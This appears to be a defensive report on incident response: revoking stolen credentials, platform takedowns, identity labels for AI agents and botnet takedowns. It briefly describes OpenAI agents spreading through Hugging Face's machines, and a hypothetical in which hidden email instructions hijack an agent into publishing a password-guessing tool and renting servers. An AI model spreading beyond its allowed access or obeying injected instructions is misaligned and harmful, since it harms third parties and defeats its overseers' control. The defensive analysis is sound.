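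Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) attributes the second attack to a rotation that was "not fully comprehensive" and left some credentials valid. Microsoft (2026) likewise traces it to an earlier incident that Aqua had not fully cleaned up. The official vulnerability record, OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), adds that the rotation took a few days and that the intruders could have used a still-valid token during that time to steal the new credentials, though it doesn't establish that they did.

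The right precaution depends on which of the two explanations is correct. If Aqua missed an old credential, it needed a better inventory. If the intruders stole new credentials during the rotation, even a perfect inventory would not have helped, and Aqua needed to issue the replacements somewhere the intruders could not read them.

Salesloft, a sales-software company, began its clean-up late and at first covered too little. *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, reports that intruders were in Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole tokens that connected its Drift chatbot to customers' accounts elsewhere. From 8 to 18 August, the intruders used the tokens to copy data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' sales records. *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth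 token theft campaign* (Paganini, 2025) explains that those records contained more credentials, including Amazon keys, and that the intruders were looking for them.

On 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would invalidate the old tokens. The notice didn't say that anyone had stolen them, as KrebsOnSecurity (2025) points out, so customers had little reason to hurry or to search for other stolen keys. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruders had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection (The Stack, 2025). The misuse Google found was on 9 August, before Salesloft's notice, but customers who had followed that notice exactly could still have had a stolen email token in circulation on 28 August.

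People rather than AI agents appear to have directed both campaigns. The cases are still good evidence about revocation, because a service treats a stolen token the same way whether a person or an AI agent presents it.

### Revoke at once, or everything together

Responders disagree about whether to cancel each credential as soon as they find it or to map the intruder's access first and cancel everything together. Cancelling at once limits the damage already under way and gives the intruder less time to create new footholds, which matters with AI agents because they can work quickly. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems within hours in July, so two days of quiet mapping could have let them gain much more access.

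The argument for waiting is that the first cancellation can warn the intruder, who may use the remaining access to hide or to create new credentials. Some malware is also built to cause damage when it loses access. An agent that isn't trying to keep its access may not resist, as in the July lockout, but responders can't count on that when they don't know what the agent is trying to do.

The Trivy case supports cancelling every credential at once, but it doesn't show that responders should leave an intruder alone while they investigate. According to the vulnerability record, the weakness was the gap of a few days between the first replacement and the last cancellation. Aqua could have closed that gap before fully tracing the intrusion by disabling all the project's automated accounts and tokens at once, as it did after the second attack. This requires a list of everything the organisation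 has issued, which is easier to compile than a list of everything the intruder has used. After the Drift thefts, Google similarly told customers to revoke and investigate anything connected to Drift, without waiting for proof that each token had been stolen.

In a routine key rotation, staff issue the new key, switch their programs to it and then cancel the old one, so nothing stops working. After an intrusion, they should first cut off whatever could read the new key, even if that stops legitimate programs for a while.

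At Nadia's office, a safer order would be:

1. Stop the harness and save its log.
2. Cancel the mail grant, the code-host token and the saved login key together, since each might help restore the others.
3. Disable the nightly job, cancel any run in progress and check who can still edit it.
4. Cancel the old publishing key and only then give the job a new one.
5. Close the testing account and report the stranger's mapping key.
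6. Check every platform again a few days later for new accounts, tokens or jobs.

If the office replaced the publishing key first, an agent that could still edit the job could make it reveal the new key on its next run. Steps 2 to 4 might leave the company unable to release software for an afternoon. A similar shutdown at a hospital or a payment company could do more harm than the intruder, so responders there might have to begin with the credentials that can create or read other credentials.

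### Credentials bound to hardware

Finding every copy matters much less if nobody can copy the credential. Ganesan proposes giving each agent a separate private key for each service and keeping it in a security chip or similar protected hardware. The chip signs requests without releasing the key. The service issues short-lived access tokens that work only with a matching signature, so a thief who copied a token to another machine couldn't use it. Destroying the key would also make its outstanding tokens useless, even before they expire.

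In Ganesan's design, a separate program called the Agent Authenticator controls the key. The harness, rather than the model, identifies the service the agent is contacting, so a malicious web page can't trick the model into signing in to the wrong one. A person approves a list of permitted services and actions with a passkey, a login confirmed by fingerprint or PIN on a phone or laptop. Riskier actions, such as publishing software, need fresh approval each time. The authenticator also records every signature it grants or refuses, which would give responders much of the inventory that Nadia had to piece together.

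Ganesan judges that the design would have blocked three of five real incidents and contained the other two. For example, Shai-Hulud relied on publishing tokens that worked from any machine, and hardware-bound keys would not have worked that way. Nobody has built the full system, so these are reasoned judgments, not test results.

Binding a key to hardware stops an intruder from copying it to another machine, but not from using it on the original one. Most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked the chip for a signature. Ganesan's authenticator tries to sign only for programs it started itself, but an intruder with administrator rights could defeat that check, and the design explicitly doesn't cover that case. OpenAI's agents had that level of control over several machines in July. Cutting off a machine would still stop the agents from using its keys, which is easier than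 tracking down copies of them.

A valid signature also doesn't show that the agent is doing what its user wanted. Surapani and colleagues note that proof of possession can stop someone from replaying a stolen token but can't show that the model chose an action for an authorised purpose. An agent with a secure key could still create the nightly job or open an account elsewhere, and both would remain after the key was revoked unless the service tied them to it.

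The protection also works only with services that adopt it. For services that accept only ordinary tokens, Ganesan's authenticator would fetch and hold the token, keeping it away from the model, but a copy leaked from anywhere else would still work. Even if the office moved all its own agents to hardware-bound keys, the stranger's mapping key would remain an ordinary string in a public repository, where another agent could find and use it.

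## How platforms take down accounts, jobs and hosted files

The office can't cancel the stranger's mapping key or delete files that an agent might leave in a stranger's account. Only the account's owner or the platform can. Platforms have long removed harmful material from customers' accounts, and the best measurements of these removals come from fake bank websites. Hosts usually took those sites down within hours when the impersonated company asked, but sites that nobody pursued could stay up for weeks.

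### One takedown, from report to removal

Suppose a support email contains hidden instructions that hijack Nadia's agent. The agent uses her account at the code host to publish a program that guesses passwords. It rents a server from a cloud company to run the program and registers a domain name so other copies can find the server. A clinic in another country then notices that someone is trying to guess its staff's passwords.

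The clinic's log shows only the server's numeric address, so its first report goes to the cloud company. Anyone can usually make such a report, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to let anyone report illegal content electronically. A complete report gives the exact location of the material, why the sender thinks it is illegal, and the sender's name and email address. Registrars, the companies that sell domain names, must show an abuse contact on their home page and can't require a login to report abuse, according to CircleID's *The Reporting Gap*.

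The cloud company then needs evidence it can match to its own records, such as the times of the login attempts. A screenshot is often enough to show that a bank page is fake, but a faulty program or an authorised security test could also produce a list of failed logins. Many reports are too weak to act on. Smigelski (2026), in *Namecheap phishing report data for 2025*, counts 432,796 phishing reports to two registrars, Namecheap and Spaceship, of which staff confirmed 27%. An unconfirmed report isn't necessarily false, since a page may vanish before staff check it, and registrars have an interest in showing that complaints are unreliable. Even so, a platform that acted on every report would probably cut off many innocent customers.

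The platform's staff or software decide what to do under its terms of service. GitHub can remove or disable the material, make it less visible, or hide or suspend the account. In this example, the cloud company shuts down the server. The clinic hasn't contacted the code host or the registrar, so the program stays public and the domain name still works until somebody traces them and sends a report to each company.

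One reason to suspend an account instead of deleting it is that investigators may later need its contents. GitHub's *Suspending and unsuspending users* covers the edition that companies run on their own machines. Suspension there immediately stops the user from logging in or transferring code, but the user's repositories and comments remain. GitHub recommends suspension over deletion where possible.

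### What each action stops

A platform has several ways to intervene, and each leaves something running or available:

| Action | What it stops | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending an account | Logins and changes by that user | Jobs that run in someone else's name |
| Disabling a scheduled job | Future runs | A run already under way |
| Deleting a file | Downloads from that platform | Copies elsewhere, and programs that already have the file |
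| Shutting down a rented machine | Every program on it | Other machines, and credentials copied from it |
| Disabling a domain name | Finding the server by that name | The server, which programs can still reach by its numeric address |

Suspending an account often disables its tokens as well as its logins. JetBrains' *Suspend User Accounts*, the manual for a smaller code host, states that suspending someone disables their personal tokens and login keys. At a cloud company, cutting off access and shutting down machines are separate steps. For example, disabling a Google service account doesn't switch off a rented machine that runs under it.

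Suspending an account has a less predictable effect on scheduled jobs. GitHub ties these jobs to a user's account, so suspending Nadia's account should stop the nightly job. But GitHub says that anyone who changes a repository's main branch becomes the user behind its scheduled jobs. If Tom had done that after the agent created the nightly job, it would run in his name and continue after Nadia's suspension. Some automation services stop a schedule when its user leaves the organisation, but also let customers run it under a system identity that isn't tied to any person.

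Platforms can also fail to fully remove a user's access. GitHub's *Fixed bug that allowed removed users to retain access to the organization* (2023) describes occasional cases in which users kept permissions after an organisation removed those users, partly because of faults in background jobs. Responders therefore need to test whether access has ended, even when the settings page shows that it has.

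After one platform deletes a file, copies may remain available elsewhere. In *Beyond Takedown*, Bae and Yagemann (2026) studied attackers who republished legitimate software modules for the programming language Go with hidden code that downloaded and ran further programs. Most Go modules come from GitHub, but programmers usually fetch them through a Google-run proxy, which keeps copies so that old software can still be built. Bae and Yagemann scanned modules that had passed through the proxy and found 2,289 malicious versions. At least 99.4% of the malicious versions that had disappeared from GitHub were still available from the proxy.

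A search of GitHub alone would also have missed most of the versions on the proxy. Bae and Yagemann found 2,113 malicious repositories by searching GitHub, but only 390 of them matched what they found through the proxy. The material had started on GitHub, but cleaning it up took both GitHub and Google. After Bae and Yagemann reported their findings, GitHub removed 684 repositories that were still live, and Google's Go team dealt with 1,377 versions.

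Disabling a domain name, by contrast, can remove too much. A registrar can put the name on hold so that it no longer leads anywhere. That works well if the attacker registered the name. But if the attacker broke into a bakery's website and added a fake bank page, a hold would take down the bakery's site and probably its email. Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025), in *INFERMAL*, therefore distinguish the two cases and leave hacked sites to the hosting company or the site's administrator, who can delete the fake page and keep the rest.

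### How long removal takes

Moore and Clayton checked several thousand fake websites twice an hour in spring 2007 (*Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, 2007). The sites stayed up for a mean of 62 hours but a median of 20, because a few sites that lasted much longer raised the mean. They estimated that a typical site collected personal details from 18 people on its first day and eight on each later day, so even a fairly quick removal came after much of the harm.

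The delay was mostly not due to hosts refusing. Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*, looked at fake sites on free web space that imitated two brands belonging to one company. Sites that the company knew about lasted 4.3 hours on average, and sites it had missed lasted 115 hours. They then compared other kinds of harmful site:

| Material | Who sought its removal | Average lifetime |
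|---|---|---|
| Fake brand pages on free web space, known to the company | The company | 4 hours |
| Fake escrow services, which steal payments for goods | Volunteers | 9 days |
| Sites recruiting people to pass on stolen money | Volunteers, as a lower priority | 13 days |
| Child sexual abuse images | Hotlines and national police forces | 30 days |
| Illegal pharmacies on rotating hijacked machines | Apparently almost nobody | 57 days |

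Moore and Clayton concluded that the motivation of whoever asks for removal matters more than the law or the attacker's technique. The pharmacies are good evidence for this, because they lasted 14 times as long as fake bank sites that used the same kind of rotating machines. The abuse images were illegal almost everywhere, but reports about them went through national police forces. The British hotline believed it had no authority to contact hosts abroad, whereas banks wrote to whichever company hosted the site. These comparisons involve different crimes and are not an experiment, but the gaps are too large to be explained by small differences between the sites.

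Firms that removed fake sites for banks also didn't share their lists of those sites, so one firm could know about a site while the firm hired to remove it did not. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing* (2008) reports that this added about five days to a site's life when the responsible firm never learned of it, and about two when it learned late. Moore told Harvard Magazine that more than a third of the fake bank pages known to two large firms were unknown to the one hired to remove them.

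Recent figures range from minutes to weeks:

| Measurement | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DNS Research Federation, to May 2025 | Reported domains disabled by a registrar or registry | About 20% within a day and 55% within a week |
| NetBeacon Institute | Reported domains dealt with by anyone, apparently including hosts | 80 to 90% within 30 days |
| *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* | Time from detecting a phishing domain to its deregistration | 11.5 days on average |
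| Netcraft | Phishing removals it carries out for customers | Median of 33 minutes |

Much of the spread comes from what each measurement counts. The DNS Research Federation, which supplies the comparison with NetBeacon, counts a domain as taken down only if its registrar, or the registry that runs an ending such as .com, disables it. If a hosting company deletes the fake page but leaves the domain alone, the Federation still counts the domain as active. It also counts a domain again if a new report arrives on another day. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found a longer average of 23 days for names that imitate or misspell well-known ones. The 33-minute figure in *Your Phishing Takedown Program Looks Active. But Is It Protecting Anyone?* is Netcraft's claim about its own service, though direct contacts at hosts could plausibly save that much time.

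An outsider may not be able to tell whether a platform has removed something. Bunton (2026), in *Measuring & Attributing Disruption*, gives the example of a page that returns an "access forbidden" error. The host may have suspended the account, or may only be blocking visitors from the researcher's country. A clinic checking whether the password-guessing server is gone would face the same uncertainty.

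Since 2024, registrars' contracts with ICANN, which coordinates domain names worldwide, have required them to act promptly on usable evidence of phishing, malware or botnets. The requirement may have helped, but the share of reported domains disabled within a day rose only from 13% in September 2024 to about 20% in May 2025. *Behind the Curtain* (2025) found that many shared hosting providers, which put many customers' sites on the same server, neither watch closely for abuse nor make customers fix it.

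A removal time that would be good for a phishing page could be too long for an agent, because the agent can use that time to open more accounts. In July, OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's machines in less time than the median life of a phishing site in 2007.

### Why an agent is harder to report

A bank can recognise its own logo on a fake page, but the signs of a misused agent may be spread over several platforms, none of which sees anything obviously wrong. Phishing gangs created the same problem deliberately. Moore and Clayton describe a gang that used meaningless domain names and hijacked machines that only relayed traffic to a hidden server. The registrar saw no bank's name in the domains, and the owner of a hijacked machine found no fake bank page on it. Austria's domain registry at first refused to remove the gang's domains. In the clinic example, the code host sees a password-testing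 tool of a kind that security firms also publish, and the cloud company sees a paying customer.

The account may also belong to someone innocent. The code host's records name Nadia, who only connected an agent, and they can even name someone who never used the agent. If software pushes code to GitHub with a deploy key, a login key for one repository, the job's page shows the administrator who approved the key as the person who pushed. Suspending the administrator might stop the activity, but it would also stop their own work and leave the key's real user unidentified.

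The platform often can't tell which developer to call, or even that an agent is involved. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, 45.6% run them on shared API keys, and the rest let them use people's credentials. In July, Hugging Face had to respond without knowing whose agents it was dealing with.

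There may also be nobody with as strong a motive to pursue removal as a bank that is being impersonated. An agent that stores files in a forgotten account impersonates no company and may cost the account's owner nothing. Moore and Clayton's results suggest that such a foothold would last longer than a fake bank page. The agent's developer might press hard for removal to protect its reputation, but only after learning that its agent was responsible.

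Removed material can also come back. Moore and Clayton found that about 22% of hijacked machines used for phishing were hijacked again within 24 weeks, often because nobody had fixed the original weakness. An agent that has lost one account may be able to open another automatically. Nosyk and colleagues found that registrars whose customers could create accounts or register domains through an API had 401% more malicious registrations, after allowing for other factors such as price. This is a correlation from a study of phishing domains, not agents, but an agent could use the same interfaces.

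### Labels for agents and their traffic

If an agent's requests carried a reliable label, a platform could block that agent without suspending its user, and would know whom to contact. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish several things a label can refer to: the trained model, an agent set up for a particular job, a single running program, and a delegated right. Knowing only the model would not help the code host much, because thousands of customers may run agents on the same one. The host would need to identify the particular agent and an operator who can stop it.

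Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard for automated web traffic, provides part of this with signatures:

1. The agent's operator, which may be the developer or the deployer, publishes a public key on its own website.
2. The agent's software signs each web request with the matching private key and states where to find the public one.
3. The platform fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the platform knows which operator vouches for the request and can apply its own rules to that operator's agents.

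Otsuka and colleagues describe other products that address different parts of the problem. One checks the identity behind an agent much as a bank checks a new customer. Another uses an agent's origin and delegated rights to tell authorised agents from malicious bots. The products use incompatible credentials, and none of the standards Otsuka and colleagues reviewed covers an agent's identity from creation to retirement.

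More basically, an agent using stolen credentials doesn't have to label itself. It could send requests from a plain script with Nadia's token, and the code host would attribute the requests to Nadia. Requiring a label on every automated request would block many harmless programs that have none, and an agent controlling Nadia's own browser could still pass for her. Like hardware-bound keys, labels also can't show that an agent is doing what its user wanted.

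Labels would still help with agents that make mistakes or fall for hidden instructions while running in their usual software. The hijacked agent in Nadia's office would keep signing its requests, because the harness adds the signature whether or not the model has been misled. The code host could contact the operator when it first saw the password-guessing program. The signatures would stop once the agent moved to the rented server and ran its own script.

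### Wrongful suspension, appeals and lost evidence

On 26 May 2026, GitHub's automated review system suspended an account that GitHub used to run customers' automated jobs. New jobs failed to start for 96 minutes, and GitHub's *Incident with Actions and Pages* (2026) reports that the suspension also hid some users' comments and other material. GitHub restored the account at 12:16 UTC, but some jobs kept failing for another 40 minutes, partly because a related service still had the old account status in its memory. GitHub then made a list of its service accounts that automated systems can't suspend.

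GitHub could see its own mistake and reverse it within two hours, but an ordinary customer has to persuade the platform. Moore and Clayton recount two experiments which suggest that hosts may also remove material because of a false complaint. In 2003, researchers posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, a nineteenth-century book, with a British host and an American one, then complained anonymously that it was still in copyright. The British host removed it, but the American host asked for a declaration under penalty of perjury, which the researchers wouldn't make. In a similar Dutch test the following year, seven of ten hosts removed a text that was out of copyright. Nobody objected on the customer's behalf in either experiment, so the results don't show how hosts settle a dispute.

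Under American copyright law, a customer whose material has been taken down can demand it back by giving their identity and accepting the court's authority. The host must then restore it after 10 to 14 days unless the dispute has gone to court. That could be a long time for a company whose software people download every day.

The EU's Digital Services Act covers more than copyright. A hosting company that suspends an account or removes material because it is illegal or breaks the company's terms generally has to tell the user why, and whether it used automation. Online platforms, which make users' material available to the public, must also accept free complaints for at least six months and can't rely on automation alone to decide them. They must temporarily stop processing reports from people who frequently submit clearly baseless ones. The smallest companies are mostly exempt from these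 extra duties. A cloud company that only rents out private servers generally isn't an online platform, so it has to give its customers reasons but doesn't have to offer the complaint procedure.

GitHub likewise accepts appeals for six months, and may restore an account if the user agrees to follow its rules and has fixed the violation. Nadia could show that she had removed the agent. An appeal would not get the office's software back online the same afternoon, so a platform that wants to act quickly has good reason to start with the narrowest step that would work. Until August 2026, GitHub's emergency control for organisations cancelled all of a user's credentials at once, according to Private DevOps' *GitHub credential revocation by token type*. Administrators can now, for example, cancel only personal access tokens and leave the user's login keys active.

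Fast removal can also destroy evidence. Bae and Yagemann could no longer study malicious code once it was gone from GitHub, although the Go proxy often still had a copy. For a time, Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, which handles reports of child sexual abuse images, told the police about British sites two days before it told the host, so that officers could record what was there. Waiting two days would be risky with an active agent. A platform can usually act quickly and still preserve evidence by cutting off access and keeping a copy of the files, logs and disks. However, shutting down a machine erases anything held only in its working memory, which might include the instructions an agent's program was following.

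### Hosts that refuse, and systems with no single owner

Some hosting companies attract criminals by ignoring complaints, a service known as bulletproof hosting. Arnold (2026), in *Botnet Spotlight*, an article for the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus, judges that most of the remaining bulletproof hosts are physically in Western countries. Distance therefore isn't their main protection. Many use what Arnold calls a "separation of liabilities", which, as the name suggests, divides the business so that each part can disclaim responsibility for the rest.

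Better behaviour by large platforms may push abuse towards hosts like these. In the second half of 2025, the number of active servers controlling botnets fell by 43% at Amazon and 41% at Google, but rose at several other hosts. Arnold expects such servers to move elsewhere rather than decline for good. When a host refuses to act, responders can ask the network that connects it to the internet to cut it off, ask the registrar to disable its customers' domain names, or block its addresses on their own networks. The police may be able to seize the machines.

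On some systems, no company can remove a file completely. One is the InterPlanetary File System, which Nosyk and colleagues include among the services that criminals abuse. It identifies a file by a fingerprint of its contents, and any participating computer that has the file can supply it. Each participant can delete its own copy, and a company that runs a web gateway to the system can block the file there, but neither can delete the copies other participants hold. Data is even harder to remove from public blockchains, because thousands of computers keep the same record and reject versions with an old entry erased.

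An agent could leave stolen data or instructions for other programs in either kind of system. Some blockchains can also run small programs that nobody can delete, though someone has to pay each time one runs. A language model is far too large to run that way, so the agent itself must run on an ordinary computer, and whoever controls that computer can shut the agent down.

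## Botnet takedowns and what they achieved

A botnet is a set of hijacked devices controlled by one operator. Since at least 2008, police forces and technology companies have tried to shut botnets down, usually while the devices stayed with owners who didn't know anything was wrong. These attempts are probably the best evidence of what happens when people try to remove an intruder from thousands of other people's machines at once. Many reduced the harm for only a few weeks. Botnets tended to come back when their operators were still free and vulnerable devices were still easy to find.

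### How a botnet gets its orders

A device joins a botnet when someone gets a malicious program onto it, for example through an email attachment or a factory password that nobody changed. Engineers call the infected device a bot. On most botnets, the program then works like this:

1. It looks up the address of a command server.
2. It connects to the server and asks for orders.
3. The server replies with an order, such as sending spam, installing another program or joining a DDoS attack (a flood of traffic from many devices that knocks a website offline).
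4. The program carries out the order, waits and asks again.

The bots usually open the connection to the command server because many of them sit behind home routers that block incoming connections. If they can't find the server, the operator has no easy way to reach them, so operators have put a lot of effort into how bots look up its address.

The simplest way to send orders to bots is to write one domain name into their program, but anyone who takes over that name also takes over the bots. Conficker, which spread through a flaw in Windows from November 2008, avoided this by calculating 250 new domain names every day. Its operators needed to register only one to send orders, while defenders had to block all 250 (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015, *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*). In peer-to-peer botnets, the bots pass orders to each other without a central server. Some operators now use public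 blockchains. Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group, describes a botnet called Aeternum whose operators write their orders into small programs on a blockchain, where the bots read them.

### The methods and what each leaves behind

Police can seize a botnet's command servers, which stops the operator's commands and may also give investigators the operator's records, including customers and stolen passwords. The devices stay infected and keep checking for commands, so the operator may be able to resume if they have another server that the bots can find. In an action announced on 2 June 2026, Dutch police and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) traced at least 17 million infected devices to 200 servers in the Netherlands. The police seized several of the servers for their investigation, and the hosting company took the botnet offline (NCSC, 2026).

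Responders can also cut off the company that hosts a botnet's command servers. In November 2008, internet providers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company, because several spam botnets had their command servers there. Disconnecting a host is quick and can disrupt several botnets at once, but the operators can still rent servers elsewhere.

In sinkholing, investigators take control of the domain names that bots look up and point them at their own server, which records each connection and gives no orders. With Conficker, researchers worked out the formula that generated the names, and a group of companies and registries then registered or blocked each day's names in advance. The group twice made small mistakes in March 2009, and the operators used them to regain part of the botnet and install a new version that generated 50,000 names a day.

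The sinkhole still succeeded, and the operators eventually abandoned Conficker. But Asghari and colleagues found that nearly a million machines were still infected about six years later. Countries with national centres that help people clean their computers did no better than others. The infections seemed to disappear even more slowly than people replaced computers running the old Windows XP. Some of the machines had also caught GameoverZeus, a newer botnet, which suggests that a machine nobody cleans remains open to other intruders.

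Investigators can also sinkhole a peer-to-peer botnet, typically by joining it and giving the bots the addresses of machines the investigators control. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Sality Botnet Linked to 11 Million IPs Disrupted After 23 Years* that American and European authorities used this method against Sality. The 11 million are internet addresses, not machines. Many home connections change address regularly, and Asghari and colleagues warn that counting addresses can overstate the number of infected machines tenfold within days.

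A more direct method is to remove the malicious program from people's devices. Operators usually give their bots an update feature, and investigators who control the command server can use it to send an uninstaller. They generally ask a court for permission first, because they are changing computers that belong to people who aren't suspects. The uninstaller doesn't remove anything else the botnet installed, and it often doesn't fix the weakness that let the malicious program in.

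In early 2024, the FBI obtained a court's approval to delete malicious files from hundreds of routers that Russian military intelligence was controlling with a program called Moobot. It also blocked remote access to the routers, but warned that resetting one without changing its factory password would expose it again. Other people could still use Moobot. *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity* (Lake, 2026) describes an exposed server that held the program's source code and records of active attacks.

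Arrests can remove the person who would otherwise rebuild the botnet, but they don't clean any devices, and the police may be unable to reach a suspect in another country. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that malicious downloads fell suddenly around the world in November 2015, when Russian authorities acted against the operators of Dyre, a program that stole banking logins. Other arrests have had no such visible effect.

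### Emotet, TrickBot and Qakbot

The Emotet botnet spread by email and installed other criminals' programs for a fee. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over several hundred of its servers. The U.S. Justice Department said Emotet had infected more than 1.6 million computers in about the previous nine months. Investigators replaced the program on Emotet's servers with their own version, which infected computers downloaded as an ordinary update. The new version cut the computers off from the operators and then deleted itself on 25 April.

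The Emotet takedown was unusually thorough, but it didn't remove the other programs that Emotet had installed. These often included TrickBot, another botnet, which had survived an earlier takedown. In mid-November 2021, almost ten months after the Emotet takedown, researchers saw machines infected with TrickBot downloading a new version of Emotet.

That earlier takedown, in autumn 2020, targeted TrickBot. The US military's Cyber Command reportedly sent infected computers a false setting that made them look for their command server at their own address. In October, Microsoft used a court order to disable TrickBot's servers in the United States and worked with hosts and internet providers in other countries. It first identified 69 servers, and the operators then tried to add 59. Within about a week, Microsoft reported that it had disabled 120 of the 128.

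TrickBot's operators also turned to EmerDNS, a naming system that keeps its records on a blockchain and, unlike the ordinary domain name system, has no registrar that can hand a name to investigators. Enough of TrickBot survived to bring Emotet back a year later. TrickBot's operators shut it down themselves in early 2022, after moving on to newer programs.

In August 2023, the FBI took control of the Qakbot botnet by redirecting its traffic through FBI servers, then sent the infected computers an uninstaller. The Justice Department counted more than 700,000 infected computers and seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency, but announced no arrests. On 11 December, Microsoft saw a new version of Qakbot arriving in emails to hotel businesses. The campaign was small, so it doesn't show that the botnet had regained its former size. In 2025, American prosecutors charged a Russian man with leading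 the group behind Qakbot and alleged that he had carried on after the takedown by tricking companies' employees into giving him access.

The uninstallers appear to have worked on the machines they reached, but they did not stop the operators of Emotet and Qakbot from spreading new versions afterwards.

### The March 2026 action

On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted together against four botnets called Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad. The botnets had hijacked more than three million devices, mostly video recorders, web cameras and routers, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Their operators rented the devices to other criminals. Aisuru had issued more than 200,000 attack commands, JackSkid more than 90,000, KimWolf more than 25,000 and Mossad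 more than 1,000. Some attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, a record.

American investigators seized domain names and virtual servers, while police in Canada and Germany targeted suspected operators and more of the infrastructure. Canadian police searched a house in Ottawa that day and, two months later, arrested a 23-year-old man on suspicion of building and running KimWolf. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) had named him in February. The Justice Department said the action would limit or eliminate the botnets' ability to attack, but it didn't announce that anyone had cleaned the devices.

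KimWolf's developers had already prepared for a seizure. Defenders had disrupted its domain names twice in December 2025. *Kimwolf Exposed*, by XLab, a Chinese security laboratory that took over one of the domains, describes how the operators began using blockchain names in response. Unit 42's *Kimwolf v7* examines a later version, found on 3 February 2026. This version looks up its command server in the Ethereum Name Service, a directory on the Ethereum blockchain, through five public gateways that it tries in random order. If the lookup fails, it uses a fixed address on Tor, a network that hides where a server is.

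As a result, investigators have no registrar to serve with an order for the name, and Tor conceals the host of the backup server, according to CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say*. Investigators could still seize a command server if they found it, but Unit 42 traced 22 related servers to one network in Saint Petersburg, where American or Canadian police would probably get little help.

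CyberScoop reported in August that KimWolf was still running. But Unit 42 had found a new version more than six weeks before the March seizure, so its existence doesn't show that anyone rebuilt the botnet afterwards. CyberScoop also notes that nobody knows whether the original operators made that version or someone else used the name.

For the combined effect of the action, the best clue is the number of very large attacks. The counts come from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, and cover attacks above one terabit per second on its network:

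| Quarter | Attacks above 1 terabit per second |
|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 219 |
| January to March 2026 | 130 |
| April to June 2026 | 805 |
| July to September 2026 | 251 |

The figures for the first two quarters are in SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare says 1 Tbps DDoS attacks grew sixfold in the second quarter* (2026). In its report on July to September, Cloudflare (2026) suggests that the fall to 251 may reflect the March action. That is possible, particularly as the alleged KimWolf operator was arrested in May, but attacks rose more than sixfold in the quarter after the servers were seized. Even after the fall, there were nearly twice as many as in the first quarter. The figures don't identify which botnet launched each attack, so they don't show whether the four botnets recovered or others replaced them.

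Other botnets were ready to take over the devices. KimWolf had spread to devices inside home networks, many of them TV boxes with a maintenance feature that anyone on the same network could use without a password. The security firm Synthient disclosed the weakness in January 2026, which slowed KimWolf. But KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that by March several rival botnets were copying the technique and competing for the same devices. Cloudflare names two newer variants, Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot, that were active by autumn.

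Large takedowns continued during the year. In April, police in 21 countries acted against services that sell DDoS attacks, taking down 53 domains and arresting four people, according to Cloudflare's (2026) report on the first half of the year. From 15 to 19 June, Operation Endgame, a long-running international campaign, disabled 326 servers and 142 domains behind three malware services (Eurojust, *Operation Endgame continues*, 2026). One of these services, StealC, collected passwords from infected computers, and seizing its servers doesn't invalidate passwords that were already sold. In November, Google and its partners dismantled a botnet of 1.3 million TV boxes sold with the malicious software already installed, so owners could have avoided the infection only by not buying the boxes (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026).

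### How long the effects last

Announcements of takedowns usually count the servers seized, but the number of attacks or spam messages afterwards is a better measure of success. In 2015, Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data*, used ten years of spam to test twelve takedowns. They ran a spam trap, a set of email addresses that no real person used, and counted the machines that sent messages to it through 260 internet providers in 60 countries. They then estimated how far each takedown had changed the share of the providers' customers whose machines were sending spam:

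| Takedown | Method | Change in first week | Change over six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, 2008 | Communications cut | −17% | +45% |
| Mariposa, 2009 | Control of command servers | +36% | +35% |
| Waledac, 2010 | Communications cut | Not significant | −4% |
| Spamit, 2010 | Closed by its operators | Not significant | +6% |
| Bredolab, 2010 | Seizure and arrest | −12% | −17% |
| Rustock, 2011 | Seizure | −20% | −14% |
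| Coreflood, 2011 | Communications cut | −7% | +14% |
| Kelihos, 2011 | Communications cut | +6% | +32% |
| Kelihos variant, 2012 | Communications cut | Not significant | +30% |
| Hermes-Carberp, 2012 | Arrest | +21% | +9% |
| Grum, 2012 | Communications cut | −11% | +49% |
| Virut, 2013 | Communications cut | −22% | +114% |

Six of the twelve takedowns reduced spam in the first week, but only three reduced it over the full six weeks. The two with the largest lasting reductions, Bredolab and Rustock, both involved physically seizing servers. After six weeks, Edwards and colleagues found no further change that they could attribute to any takedown.

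Two cases are too few to prove that seizures work better, and the police may have seized servers mainly where they already had good information and local help. The large increases are also hard to interpret, because spam can rise for reasons unrelated to a takedown, and some takedowns happened so close together that the model couldn't separate their effects. Mariposa's increase probably happened because its operators regained control and attacked several internet providers. With only one spam trap, the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern of short-lived effects.

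Spam still fell substantially during the decade, and Edwards and colleagues think other measures were probably the main reason. Email providers improved their filters, and Visa tightened its rules for merchants after researchers found that a handful of banks processed most of the payments for goods advertised by spam. Within months, spammers were struggling to get paid, and banks were much harder for them to replace than servers.

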